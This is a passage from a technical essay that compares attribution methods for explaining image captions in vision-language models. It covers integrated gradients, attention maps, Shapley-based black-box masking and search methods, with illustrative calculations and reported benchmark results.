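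The complete method would not be easy to move to a current model. Current models have dozens of attention layers, along with normalisation and gating steps that these two captioners lack. Shen (2025) notes in *GLIMPSE* that simple extensions of LRP to Transformers produce unstable maps and, because of the softmax, no longer keep the total relevance constant from layer to layer. A new type of layer can therefore require new theory as well as new code.

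### How much libraries automate

One reply to Cafagna and colleagues is that IG needs only gradients, which frameworks such as PyTorch compute automatically for any network built from differentiable operations. Libraries such as Captum do the rest of the calculation.

In Salesforce's *Integrated-gradient for visual language tasks*, a worked example with BLIP, the user supplies the model, a function that prepares the image and text, the layer that receives the attributions, the tokenizer and the score. The library then makes the blends, computes the gradients and draws the result. Nearly everything the user supplies can change with the model. The example scores how well a given sentence matches a photograph and attributes that score to the words of the sentence. A map of image regions for one word of a generated caption would need a different score and a different layer.

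The reply is therefore right that the formula and the main loop stay the same from model to model. It doesn't cover the cropping, the baseline or how scores are assigned to places, which are the parts where a new design causes trouble. Adapting IG probably takes hours or days for someone who knows the new model well.

Attention maps depend more on the details of the software. The widely used Transformers library runs fused attention by default, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. Changing to basic attention takes one line of code, and users can set the vision and text parts separately. In a discussion titled *Output logits differ significantly for differenet attn_implementations on image inputs*, a user reports that asking for attention weights changed the logits, probably because the library had switched to the slower basic attention. It is worth checking that the caption's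 probability is nearly unchanged after the switch.

Writing a custom attention function to record the weights carries a greater risk. Hugging Face warns that the user must also register a matching mask function. Otherwise the library passes no mask, and the model may silently lose limits such as a sliding window or the rule that a word can't attend to later words. The map would then describe a different model. Updates can also break a working map. Version 5 of the same library stopped returning the attention weights of CLIP's encoders, which is at least easy to notice, and a later correction, *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*, restored them.

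A common library also makes it easier to move a method between models. In *Token Activation Map*, Li (2025) ran experiments on seven models from three families (Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5), all using the Transformers library. These models all put visual tokens and text into one sequence, so the experiments don't show that the method would move as easily to a captioner with cross-attention.

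### What "model-agnostic" means

GLIMPSE, which combines attention and gradients over a whole answer, works only with some models, although Shen calls it model-agnostic. It needs the attention tensors from every layer and one backward pass for each word piece the model writes, so a user of an online service can't run it. It also requires the image, the prompt and the answer to form a single sequence, which rules out BLIP and other captioners with cross-attention.

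In this usage, "model-agnostic" means that the method isn't tied to one member of a family of models. Cafagna and colleagues use the same word for black-box methods. A claim that a method is model-agnostic is therefore hard to judge without knowing what access the method requires and how many models it has worked on. Shen's experiments all used one model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters.

Those experiments also show that a method can apply in principle to a whole family of models and still need adjusting for a particular one. Shen first ran the method of Chefer and colleagues through all 64 layers of the language model. The rank correlation between its maps and human attention was −0.153. When Shen used only the last 12 layers, the correlation rose to 0.171, and the deletion score over the first 30% of patches improved from 0.896 to 0.719. The change takes one line of code, but someone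 has to discover that it is necessary, and another model may need a different number of layers.

Black-box methods avoid most of this work, though the computation they need still depends on the model. Gu and colleagues point out that in current models, testing a single altered image can mean running the visual encoder, fusing its output with the text and generating the answer. The method that Cafagna and colleagues propose still needs some adaptation. They call it a hybrid because it can work without the model's internals but uses the model's visual encoder to choose regions where possible. They adapted that step to several architectures and offer an alternative for those that don't suit it.

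A change in how a model generates text can affect every kind of token-level explanation. Diffusion language models fill in many words in parallel over a series of steps, instead of generating them from left to right. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) had to adapt Grad-CAM for these models in *Diffusion-CAM*. They choose a step at which the model's internal sequence still contains all the image tokens. In LaViDa, only the first step does. They try several layers to pick one, and use stored layout information to find the image tokens. The score is the sum of the final logits of the selected answer tokens.

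In such a model, no fixed set of words precedes "sofa", so the probability of "sofa" after "a dog on a" no longer describes a step that the model takes. Greying out the dog and reading that probability uses no gradients or attention weights, but it still requires choosing which of the other words to give the model.

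## Going from single words to the whole caption

Cafagna and colleagues argue that methods such as Integrated Gradients (IG) can explain tokens but not a whole caption, because a caption has no single number to divide among the parts of the image. They also object to the amount of computation, since SHAP, the attribution method they build on, would need a separate run for every token. Using the caption's log-probability largely resolves both objections, but it has other problems.

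### Adding the maps together

A fixed caption's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

log p(caption | image) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

IG satisfies linearity, one of the axioms Sundararajan and colleagues used to justify it. At every blend between the baseline and the photograph, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the factor (x − x′) is the same for every token. Adding the tokens' IG maps therefore gives exactly the IG map of the caption's log-probability, as long as all the maps use the same baseline and layer.

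The table shows this for "a dog on a sofa", with the blurred photograph as the baseline. The regional scores are made up for this example, but each word's scores still add up to the second captioner's log-likelihood ratio for that word.

| Word | Dog region | Sofa region | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| dog | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| on | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
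| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sofa | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Whole caption | 3.95 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 7.3 |

The dog region accounts for 54% of the total, the sofa region for 40% and the background for 6%. A complete calculation would also have a row for the stop token. Without that row, the map explains the five words as the start of any caption that begins with them, including "a dog on a sofa bed".

The whole-caption map needs no more passes through the model than the map for one word. A Transformer decoder returns the probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed caption in one forward pass, so we can add up their log-probabilities and compute one gradient per blend. With 50 steps, that takes 50 backward passes instead of the 250 needed for five separate maps. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are linear too, so Cafagna and colleagues could also have explained the caption's log-probability in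 one run. Separate maps are still useful for showing which word each region supports.

Adding the word maps gives the exact map for the caption only if the scores are for log-probabilities and the maps haven't been rescaled. Many published maps show each word's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Adding maps rescaled this way makes "on" count about as much as "dog" and raises the background's share of the total from 6% to 16%.

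Other attribution methods can use the same score without sharing this property. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains a whole answer through the summed log-probability of its content tokens. It multiplies each attention weight on an image token by the gradient of that sum, takes the absolute value, and averages over layers, heads and content tokens. Because of the absolute values, the map can't show whether a region supported or opposed the answer, and its scores don't add up to a change in log-probability. Attention weights can also be averaged over the words of a caption, but the result doesn't break any output score into parts.

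### What the total leaves out

A caption's log-probability applies to one exact wording. Suppose that blurring the dog's face lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the probability of "puppy" from 0.3 to 0.6. The log-probability of "a dog on a sofa" falls by 0.69 at that step, so the face gets a noticeable score, although the captioner would still describe nearly the same scene.

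If the alternatives are known in advance, we can add up the probabilities of several captions and explain the logarithm of the total. In this example, "dog" and "puppy" together have a probability of 0.9 before and after the blur, so the face gets no attribution for the change of word. IG works on this score without modification. But three words for the dog and three for the sofa already make nine captions, and a long description has too many paraphrases to list. Cafagna and colleagues avoid listing them by comparing the meanings of captions.

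A few tokens can also dominate the sum. "Dog" and "sofa" supply 96% of the total above, which seems reasonable for such a short caption. But if the captioner writes "beagle", that word may be so unlikely given the blurred image that its log-likelihood ratio is 8. The whole-caption map would then mostly show evidence for the breed. Long descriptions can have the opposite problem, because a hundred function words with ratios of 0.05 add up to 5, which is more than "dog" contributes.

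Reading the table's rows separately can also mislead. With the words fixed, the gradient for "sofa" includes image information that passes through the model's internal states at earlier words, but not the image's effect on which earlier words the model chose.

For example, a captioner might begin with "a dog" 90% of the time and "a blanket" 10% of the time, and greying out the dog might reverse these probabilities. With or without the dog region, it gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6 after "a dog on a" and 0.2 after "a blanket on a". Under teacher forcing with "a dog on a", the dog region therefore has no effect on "sofa". But when the captioner writes freely, greying out the dog lowers the overall probability of "sofa" from 0.56 to 0.24.

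The caption's total includes the image's effect on the choice of "dog", but only through the row for "dog". So the whole-caption map is correct for this exact caption, while the map for "sofa" alone understates how much the dog mattered.

### One mask for several words

Xing and colleagues' mask search skips filler words and explains only the tokens that depend on the image. They adapted it from iGOS++, a method for explaining image classifiers. iGOS++ multiplies two masks to get the final map. One marks regions whose removal lowers the score, and the other marks regions whose restoration raises it. Xing and colleagues use a single mask for both purposes.

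In the running example, the combined score of "dog" and "sofa" is −0.6 with the real photograph and −7.6 with the blurred one. The table shows the values the search would compare if the effects of the regions simply added up and each marked region carried a penalty of 1. The search looks for the lowest value in the last column.

| Marked regions | Score with them blurred | Score with only them sharp | Difference | Difference plus penalty |
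|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −4.4 | −3.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sofa | −3.4 | −4.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Dog and sofa | −7.2 | −1.0 | −6.2 | −4.2 |
| Whole image | −7.6 | −0.6 | −7.0 | −4.0 |

The search selects the dog and the sofa together. Without the penalty, it would mark the whole image. The mask shows that both regions matter for the caption but not which word each one supports, so it gives less detail than the table of IG scores.

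A real mask has many cells with values between 0 and 1, and the search can settle on a poor solution. Xing and colleagues found this harder to avoid with long answers, which often depend on several parts of the image. They therefore add an extra penalty that makes the problem smoother at the start and fades as the search continues. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, the penalty raised the insertion score from 0.794 to 0.811 and lowered the deletion score from 0.381 to 0.366. A penalty ten times as strong made both scores much worse, at 0.705 for insertion and 0.514 for deletion.

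On this dataset, the choice of baseline affected the insertion score more than the choice of which words were explained. Explaining the whole answer instead of the selected tokens lowered the score from 0.811 to 0.784. Replacing the blurred baseline with random noise lowered it to 0.696, and using a blank image lowered it to 0.644.

LLaVA-Bench, the only dataset in the study designed for open-ended answers, is the closest to captioning. On this dataset, the method's insertion score for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.864, compared with 0.824 for the best existing method. The gap was wider for LLaVA-OneVision, at 0.803 to 0.655. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the search has little information to guide it when the real and blurred images produce similar scores.

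Chen and colleagues also compared explanations of full sentences with explanations of selected tokens, using their search method, EAGLE. On one of their faithfulness measures, EAGLE's lead over the best competing method for Qwen2.5-VL was 25.0% for full sentences and 41.9% for the tokens most sensitive to the image. For InternVL3.5, the leads were 22.2% and 38.4%. Filler words in full sentences may reduce the differences between methods. Chen and colleagues describe the iGOS++ maps as redundant, meaning that they mark more of the image than is needed for the answer.

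### Weighting words by confidence

GLIMPSE, the method of Shen, keeps every word but gives some words more weight than others. It has three steps:

1. In each layer, combine attention weights and gradients as Chefer and colleagues do, but give more weight to heads that attend where the gradients are positive.
2. Pass these scores through the layers, with more weight on later layers and on layers with large gradients. Each written word then has a relevance score for every image token and every prompt token.
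3. Take a weighted average of the words' image maps.

The weight of word t in the last step is proportional to

pₜ × aₜ

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the word and aₜ is the word's average relevance score for the tokens of the prompt.

Neither factor measures how much the word depends on the image. The second captioner gave the words of "a dog on a sofa" probabilities of about 0.82, 0.90, 0.74, 0.90 and 0.61. "Sofa" has the lowest confidence of the five but the second-highest log-likelihood ratio. Its relevance to the prompt would have to compensate for the low confidence. That may work for a question such as "What is the dog lying on?", but "describe this image" doesn't mention any object.

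Weighting by confidence can also hide mistakes. In one of Shen's examples, the model lists noodles among the food on a table, although there are none. The model was unsure of the word, so the area highlighted for "noodles" gets little weight in the combined map. This makes the combined map look cleaner, but someone checking the caption for hallucinations would need the separate map for "noodles".

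Shen tested GLIMPSE on the open-ended questions in VQA-HAT for which at least three people had mapped the image areas they used to answer. The table gives each method's rank correlation with these human maps and its deletion and insertion scores over the first 30% of image patches.

| Map | Correlation with human maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
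| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE beat the other automatic methods, but the human maps scored better on both faithfulness tests. The human maps therefore predicted the model's behaviour better than GLIMPSE did, even though they use no information from inside the model, so GLIMPSE still has considerable room for improvement.

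The weighting of words explains only part of GLIMPSE's lead. Without the confidence factor, the correlation with human maps fell from 0.250 to 0.185, and without the prompt factor it fell to 0.203. Removing the weighting toward later layers reduced the correlation to −0.167. Shen reported these comparisons only for agreement with human maps, so the effect of the word weights on faithfulness is unknown.

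Shen also disputes Xing and colleagues' conclusion that models can focus on very different regions from people. Xing and colleagues based this on a correlation of about −0.20 between their maps and the human maps in the same dataset. Shen attributes the negative correlation to their search, which rewards small, scattered regions. The two studies used different models and possibly different questions, so comparing them doesn't settle the dispute. But in Shen's own tests, changing the layers turned the same model's correlation from negative to positive. A single correlation is therefore poor evidence of how closely a model's use of an image resembles a person's.

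### Filtering heads and words

In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) try to measure directly whether each word depends more on the image or on the text. At each layer, they use a technique called the logit lens to convert the model's intermediate state into logits. They then compute how the chosen word's logit would change if the current position gave slightly more attention to each earlier token.

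This produces a gradient for every image token and every text token in every head. A head's weight is its largest image gradient minus its largest text gradient, or zero if the difference is negative. The weight of a whole word follows the same rule, using the largest gradients found in any head or layer:

δₜ = max(0, largest image gradient − largest text gradient)

If the largest image gradient for "dog" is 0.9 and its largest text gradient is 0.3, its weight is 0.6. If these values are 0.1 and 0.5 for "on", its weight is 0. DEX-AR rescales each word's map to run from 0 to 1 before adding the maps, so only these weights distinguish a strong map from a weak one.

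The rule works well when a word depends on either the image or the text, but not both. In one example, the model splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlights a pile of suitcases, and "case" gets almost no weight because it follows from "suit". But a word can depend strongly on both the image and the text. If "sofa" has an image gradient of 0.7 and a text gradient of 0.8, it drops out of the caption's map, even if its log-likelihood ratio is 3.0.

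DEX-AR also handles captions that name two objects of the same kind. In "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat", its map for the first "cat" highlights the gray cat and its map for the second highlights the orange one. Li's token activation method starts with the same map for both words, because the internal states at the image positions don't change as the model writes, and it needs a later correction to separate the two cats.

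To test word filtering, Bousselham and colleagues wrote answers from a template, such as "I see a bus as well as a car", and labelled the object words. Without filtering, 45.0% of the weight fell on those words. Filtering heads raised this to 63.4%, filtering words to 92.5%, and doing both to 95.0%. The template makes this an easy test, since the filler phrases are fixed and repeat within an answer. A natural caption has many words that fall between object words and filler, such as "sitting" or "next".

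The main faithfulness test replaces growing shares of the image's pixels with an average colour and measures the perplexity of the correct answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. A good map has a high perplexity score when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first and a low one when the lowest-ranked pixels are replaced first. This test is particularly interesting because it includes plain IG. The table gives results for BakLLaVA, a relative of LLaVA-1.5, on photographs from ImageNet.

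| Method | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 18.10 | 2.48 |
| IG | 13.50 | 12.77 |
| Attention times gradient | 12.60 | 3.74 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 11.15 | 4.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.49 | 4.39 |

IG came second in the first column and last in the other. Removing its lowest-ranked pixels did almost as much damage as removing its highest-ranked ones, so the ranking contained little useful information. One possible reason is that IG's lowest scores are large negative numbers, which can also mark pixels with a strong effect. Another is that removing thousands of scattered pixels damages the whole picture. Summing the scores within regions should reduce both problems, but the study did not test regional IG. The appendix gives formulas for several competing methods but not for IG, so its baseline and number of steps are unclear.

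The test hardly separates the methods on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. Every method scored between 0.88 and 0.93 for LLaVA-1.5 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. A map whose pixels had no effect would score 0.9 by the paper's formula. The main text and the appendix also define the normalised perplexity differently, so the sizes of the gaps in the table are less reliable than the order of the methods.

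DEX-AR takes 0.71 seconds per image, compared with 3.25 or 8.20 seconds for IG in different parts of the paper, so it is practical for getting a quick overview of a caption. Its tests give less reason to trust it on words like "sofa", where both the image and the earlier words contribute.

### Adding up every path

Yuan and colleagues focus on influence that passes through earlier words. In one of their examples, an officer's cap is important evidence for the answer, but direct attribution ranks it 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the words of the response raises it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raises it to 2nd.

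Their method, VTRACE, starts by estimating how much each token contributed directly to each later one. It combines the attention weights with the value vectors and keeps the part that points in the same direction as the later token's update. The results go into a matrix W, which VTRACE divides by its largest entry. Multiplying W by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, and higher powers give longer paths. Their sum is

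R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and γ sets the weight of longer paths. Yuan and colleagues use γ = 1, which counts a path's strength in full whatever its length.

The sum is finite because every link leads to a later token. In a sequence of T tokens, no path can have T links, so the T-th power of W is zero. Adding I to the series and multiplying the result by (I − γW) therefore cancels every term except I. This means the inverse in the formula gives the exact sum, without tracing the paths one by one.

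The next table gives invented links for the running example.

| From | To "dog" | To "sofa" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sofa patch | 0 | 0.4 |
| The word "dog" | – | 0.5 |

Through direct links alone, the sofa patch gets 0.4 credit for the word "sofa", four times the dog patch's 0.1. But the dog patch also has a path to "sofa" through the word "dog", with a strength of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Adding this path brings the dog patch's total to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so it ranks above the sofa patch.

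VTRACE gives each token one score by adding up the strengths of its paths to all the words being explained, then multiplying the sum by 1 plus the strength of the paths leading into the token. The scores are useful for ranking tokens but don't measure shares of the log-probability. They can also grow rapidly in long responses. If every link had a strength of 0.1 and 98 tokens lay between a patch and the final word, the paths from the patch to that word would add up to about 1,140, of which the direct link would contribute 0.1. Real links vary widely in strength, but the formula doesn't limit how much indirect paths can outweigh direct ones.

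Finally, VTRACE puts image and prompt tokens on a common scale. It scales the image scores so that the image and prompt totals have the same ratio as their Shapley contributions, which were 5 and 4 in the earlier example. If the image tokens' scores add up to 1 and the prompt tokens' scores to 8, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 10, which makes the totals 10 and 8. This scaling doesn't change the order of the image regions, so it doesn't affect a map of the image alone.

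Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, using six sets of visual reasoning questions. The model had to reason step by step before answering, and they used each method to explain the complete response. When they altered only the image, VTRACE's average insertion score was 6.8% higher than the best competitor's, and its deletion score was 9.3% lower. The table shows some of the results on MMStar. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for Transformers, and FlashTrace follows influence through a limited number of steps.

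| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.352 | 0.600 |
| AttnLRP | 0.384 | 0.563 |
| FlashTrace | 0.394 | 0.555 |
| Attention rollout | 0.439 | 0.539 |

Indirect paths account for much of this lead. Without them, the insertion score fell from 0.631 to 0.578 in a separate comparison. With direct links alone, the image received only 0.7% of the credit for the final answer. Its share rose to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. The method is also fast because it builds the matrix once and reuses it for every word. Explaining a whole response typically took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for one part.

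The benefit will probably be smaller for ordinary captions. In a reasoning response, the model may describe the image first and answer hundreds of tokens later, so the answer depends heavily on the words the model has already written. A caption usually names each object once, soon after the model reads the image. Yuan and colleagues also found that VTRACE can miss important regions that the response doesn't clearly reflect.

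VTRACE doesn't fully solve the problem of word choice either. It calculates all its links from one pass over a finished response, so they show how information moved between tokens after the words were fixed. In the blanket example, we can learn that the captioner would have written "blanket" without the dog only by hiding the dog and letting the captioner write again.

### How much of the criticism survives

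With IG, the sum of the token maps exactly explains the caption's log-probability and takes about as long to compute as one word's map. The claim that token-level methods can't explain a whole caption is therefore wrong about IG. It fairly described common practice in 2023, when published examples usually showed one map per word, and it still applies to raw attention maps.

It is less clear whether the newer methods improve on that sum. The one study that included IG ranked individual pixels rather than regions, and none of the four compared its method with regional IG scores added up over a caption. Until someone makes that comparison, a sensible default is to sum over the image-dependent words and show the separate word maps beside the total. GLIMPSE and DEX-AR combine their maps with weights that can suppress words a user wants to check.

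The part of the criticism about meaning still holds. Cafagna and colleagues are right that the way words combine matters, and a region map can't show that the dog is *on* the sofa. The log-probability depends on word order, but it scores only one exact wording. Explaining why the captioner mentioned a dog at all, whether as "dog", "puppy" or "beagle", requires a different score.

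## Explaining captions without access to the model's internals

Users of an online captioning service that keeps its weights private can hide parts of a photograph and see how the caption changes. If the service returns only text, they also need a way to measure how much two captions differ. A good measure would avoid tying the explanation to one exact wording.

### Scoring a change in meaning

Cafagna and colleagues measure the difference with sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a vector that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Their method has five steps:

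1. Caption the original photograph and compute the caption's embedding.
2. Divide the photograph into regions.
3. For each combination of regions, make a copy of the photograph that shows only those regions, and let the captioner write a new caption for it.
4. Compute the cosine between the new caption's embedding and the original's. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.
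5. Divide the result among the regions using Shapley values.

(The paper calls the number in the fourth step a distance, but its formula is the cosine itself, which measures similarity.)

The table shows invented results for the running example, which has three regions and therefore eight combinations.

| Visible regions | New caption | Similarity to "a dog on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|
| None | a grey background | 0.1 |
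| Dog | a dog lying down | 0.7 |
| Sofa | a sofa | 0.5 |
| Background | a room with a pale wall | 0.2 |
| Dog and sofa | a dog on a sofa | 1.0 |
| Dog and background | a dog in a room | 0.7 |
| Sofa and background | a sofa in a room | 0.5 |
| All three | a dog on a sofa | 1.0 |

A region's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of revealing the regions. Three regions have six orders. The dog comes first in two of them and raises the similarity by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7. In the other four it raises the similarity by 0.5. Its Shapley value is therefore (2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5) / 6, or about 0.53. The sofa gets 0.33 and the background 0.03.

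For n regions, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other regions, |S| is the number of regions in the set, and v is the similarity when only the listed regions are visible. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's score with every region shown and its score with none shown, which is 0.9 here. Interchangeable regions get equal values, and a region that never changes the output gets zero. Shapley values also handle redundancy better than hiding one region at a time. In the earlier example of the armrest and the cushions, each part gets half of the "sofa" score, because whichever part is shown first brings the whole increase, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

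The drawback is the number of captions. In their main example, Cafagna and colleagues use 11 regions, which have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. They compute the values with Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear regression to the similarities, with one coefficient per region. The regression gives a combination of k visible regions the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from n. With 11 regions, the weight is about 0.09 when only one region is visible or only one is hidden, and about 0.0007 when five are visible. If there isn't time for all the combinations, Cafagna and colleagues run those with the largest weights first. In their tests with a half, a quarter and an eighth of the combinations, this gave errors orders of magnitude smaller than random sampling did.

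Even with sampling, the number of regions is limited. With 64 regions, 4,160 combinations have only one or two regions visible or only one or two hidden, so a budget of 2,048 doesn't cover even those. Cafagna and colleagues show maps with 16, 64 and 256 regions at this budget as examples of how explanations become unreliable.

The embedding score should fall only a little when "dog" becomes "puppy", unlike a caption's log-probability. The score also includes the image's effect on word choice, because the captioner generates text freely.

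However, the score doesn't show which word a region supports, and it misses any change in probability too small to alter the text. Some services also choose words partly at random, which adds noise to the score. Captioning the unaltered photograph several times shows how much of the variation in similarity is due to chance.

### Where the regions come from

Cafagna and colleagues argue that square patches cut across objects, so they take their regions from the captioner's own image encoder. The activations of the encoder's last layer form a table A with one row for each position in the image and one column for each channel. A technique called deep feature factorisation approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones without negative entries:

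A ≈ H × W

With ten factors, H has ten columns, each with one strength for every position. Enlarging a column to the size of the photograph produces a heat map, and applying a cut-off turns it into a region. Positions with similar activations tend to end up in the same region. An eleventh region covers the rest of the photograph.

In the paper's main example, the model answers "drinking" when asked what the subject of a photograph is doing. Three regions correspond to the face, the glass and the shirt, and several others follow the edges and corners of the picture. The glass falls within one region, but a grid of 12 superpixels splits it among several.

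The regions can overlap, although Shapley values treat them as separate. Across 1,000 images, the overlap averaged 0.77% of the pixels. In most cases, assigning the shared pixels to one region made little difference, but in one example it visibly changed the map. Cafagna and colleagues conclude that removing the overlap damages the regions' meaning. The example also suggests that moving a region's boundary slightly can change its score.

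Before displaying a map, the method multiplies each region's Shapley value by the heat map the region came from, so some parts of a region look more important than others. This shading comes from the encoder's activations. The method never hides parts of a region separately, so the shading isn't evidence that some parts affected the caption more than others.

How well factorisation works depends on the encoder:

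- It works best with convolutional networks, such as the one in OFA, the model used in the experiments.
- With patch-based encoders, the activations include negative numbers, which the method first has to rescale. The regions are also coarser because they consist of whole patches.
- With object detectors, it works poorly because the boxes overlap so much. In one example, it grouped the boxes for a man, his collar, his neck and a sleeve into a region that covered much of the picture.

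For encoders that don't suit factorisation, Cafagna and colleagues use STEGO, a separate segmentation model that usually finds fewer than ten regions. They consider this second best because the regions no longer reflect how the captioner organises the image. But users of closed services, who most need a black-box method, can't access the encoder activations that factorisation requires, so they can only use a segmentation model or a simple grid.

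### What the human study compared

Cafagna and colleagues recruited 14 AI researchers from their own network to compare the factorised regions with superpixels. Each participant saw 40 images, half with each kind of region, and rated three statements from 1 (total agreement) to 5 (total disagreement). The statements were that the map was detailed enough, that it covered everything relevant, and that the participant felt they understood the model's decision. The table shows the average ratings from the preprint version, where lower is better.

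| Quality | Factorised regions | Superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| Completeness | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Satisfaction | 2.32 | 2.51 |

The median was 2 in every case. If all 560 ratings of each statement were independent, the difference in detail would be about 2.3 standard errors and the difference in satisfaction about 1.5. But each person gave 40 of the ratings, so they aren't independent and the evidence is weaker. Participants also agreed only weakly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

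The result modestly supports the claim that factorised regions look more detailed. It doesn't show that people prefer explanations of whole captions to those of single words, because both sets of maps used the same whole-output score. The outputs were also answers to questions, some as short as "drinking", rather than ordinary captions. Participants rated how convincing the maps were, which may differ from how faithful they were.

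### Segmentation and masking in later versions

Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, extended the 2023 method to photographs taken by visually impaired people. Factorisation gave noisy regions on these pictures, which are often blurred or badly framed, so they switched to segmentation models. They then measured how much the highest-scoring regions overlapped the area people had marked as containing the answer to a question.

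The choice of segmentation model mattered a great deal. For one photograph of a bottle of food supplements, the widely used model SAM found 89 segments, which have about 6 × 10²⁶ combinations. Azim and colleagues tested 300 of them. Showing each segment alone and hiding each segment alone takes 178 tests, which left only 122 for larger combinations.

They also compared three segmentation models on 50 images, with the same vision-language model, Gemma3-4B, answering the questions.

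| Segmentation model | Overlap with the marked area | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.35 | 288 |
| SAM2 | 0.37 | 216 |
| Grounded SAM2 | 0.45 | 17 |

Grounded SAM2 detects objects before outlining them, which produces fewer, larger regions. Since the vision-language model was the same in every row, the overlap of 0.35 with SAM can't be entirely due to Gemma3-4B using the wrong part of the image. Azim and colleagues report that the models often answered correctly while the maps missed the marked area. They likewise say they can't attribute this to poor grounding, because the segmentation may be at fault.

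*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses much the same approach with detected objects as regions. PixelSHAP hides each object separately, then a sample of larger combinations, and compares the embeddings of the responses. This takes only slightly more runs than there are objects. PixelSHAP worked with two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using only their text output. However, it hides only the detected objects, so the background stays visible and can't get a score, even if it is why a caption says "in a living room".

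Goldshmidt also tested three ways of hiding an object, using questions for which GPT-4o had named the object needed to answer. With Gemini, PixelSHAP ranked the named object first in 59.6% of cases when it covered each object's exact outline, and in 58.1% when it covered a full rectangle around each object. An exact outline leaves a recognisable silhouette, and a rectangle can also hide neighbouring objects. Covering the rectangle but leaving the neighbours visible raised the figure to 67.5%. Choosing the object closest to the centre of the image picked the named object in 37.5% of cases.

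### Searching for sufficient and necessary regions

If the service returns probabilities for a caption that the user supplies, embeddings are unnecessary. One could compute Shapley values for the caption's log-probability, or search for the regions that affect the probability most. EAGLE, the method of Chen and colleagues, takes the second approach. It divides the photograph into 64 superpixels and scores a set of regions S as follows:

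F(S) = Σₜ p(yₜ | only S visible) + Σₜ [1 − p(yₜ | S hidden)]

where t runs over the chosen words and the preceding words stay fixed. The first sum is high if the regions are sufficient for the words, and the second is high if they are necessary.

EAGLE then ranks the regions by greedy search. At each step it tries adding each remaining region and keeps the one that gives the highest F. The table shows this for "dog", using invented probabilities that match the earlier deletion example.

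| Step | Set tried | Probability with only these visible | Probability with these hidden | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | Sofa | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 | Background | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Dog and sofa | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Dog and background | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The dog wins the first step and the sofa the second, so the background comes last.

Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on photographs from COCO, asking each model for one factual sentence of at most 20 words. The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-CAM is a method for generated words related to Grad-CAM, and iGOS++ is Xing and colleagues' adaptation of the mask search.

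| Method | Insertion | Deletion | GPU memory (GB) | Seconds per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 47.2 | 22 |
| iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 96.9 | 63 |
| EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 17.7 | 436 |

EAGLE needs far less memory than iGOS++ because it doesn't compute gradients, but it takes about seven times as long. Its better insertion and deletion scores result partly from how F is defined, as removing each of F's sums in turn confirms. Removing the necessity sum hardly changed insertion (0.698) but worsened deletion to 0.525. Removing the sufficiency sum left deletion at 0.461 but lowered insertion to 0.618.

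The pointing game is a more independent test because EAGLE doesn't optimize for it. For object words in the same model's captions, the highest point of EAGLE's map fell inside the object's box 78% of the time, compared with 67% for iGOS++ and 54% for Li's token activation maps. These results show that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

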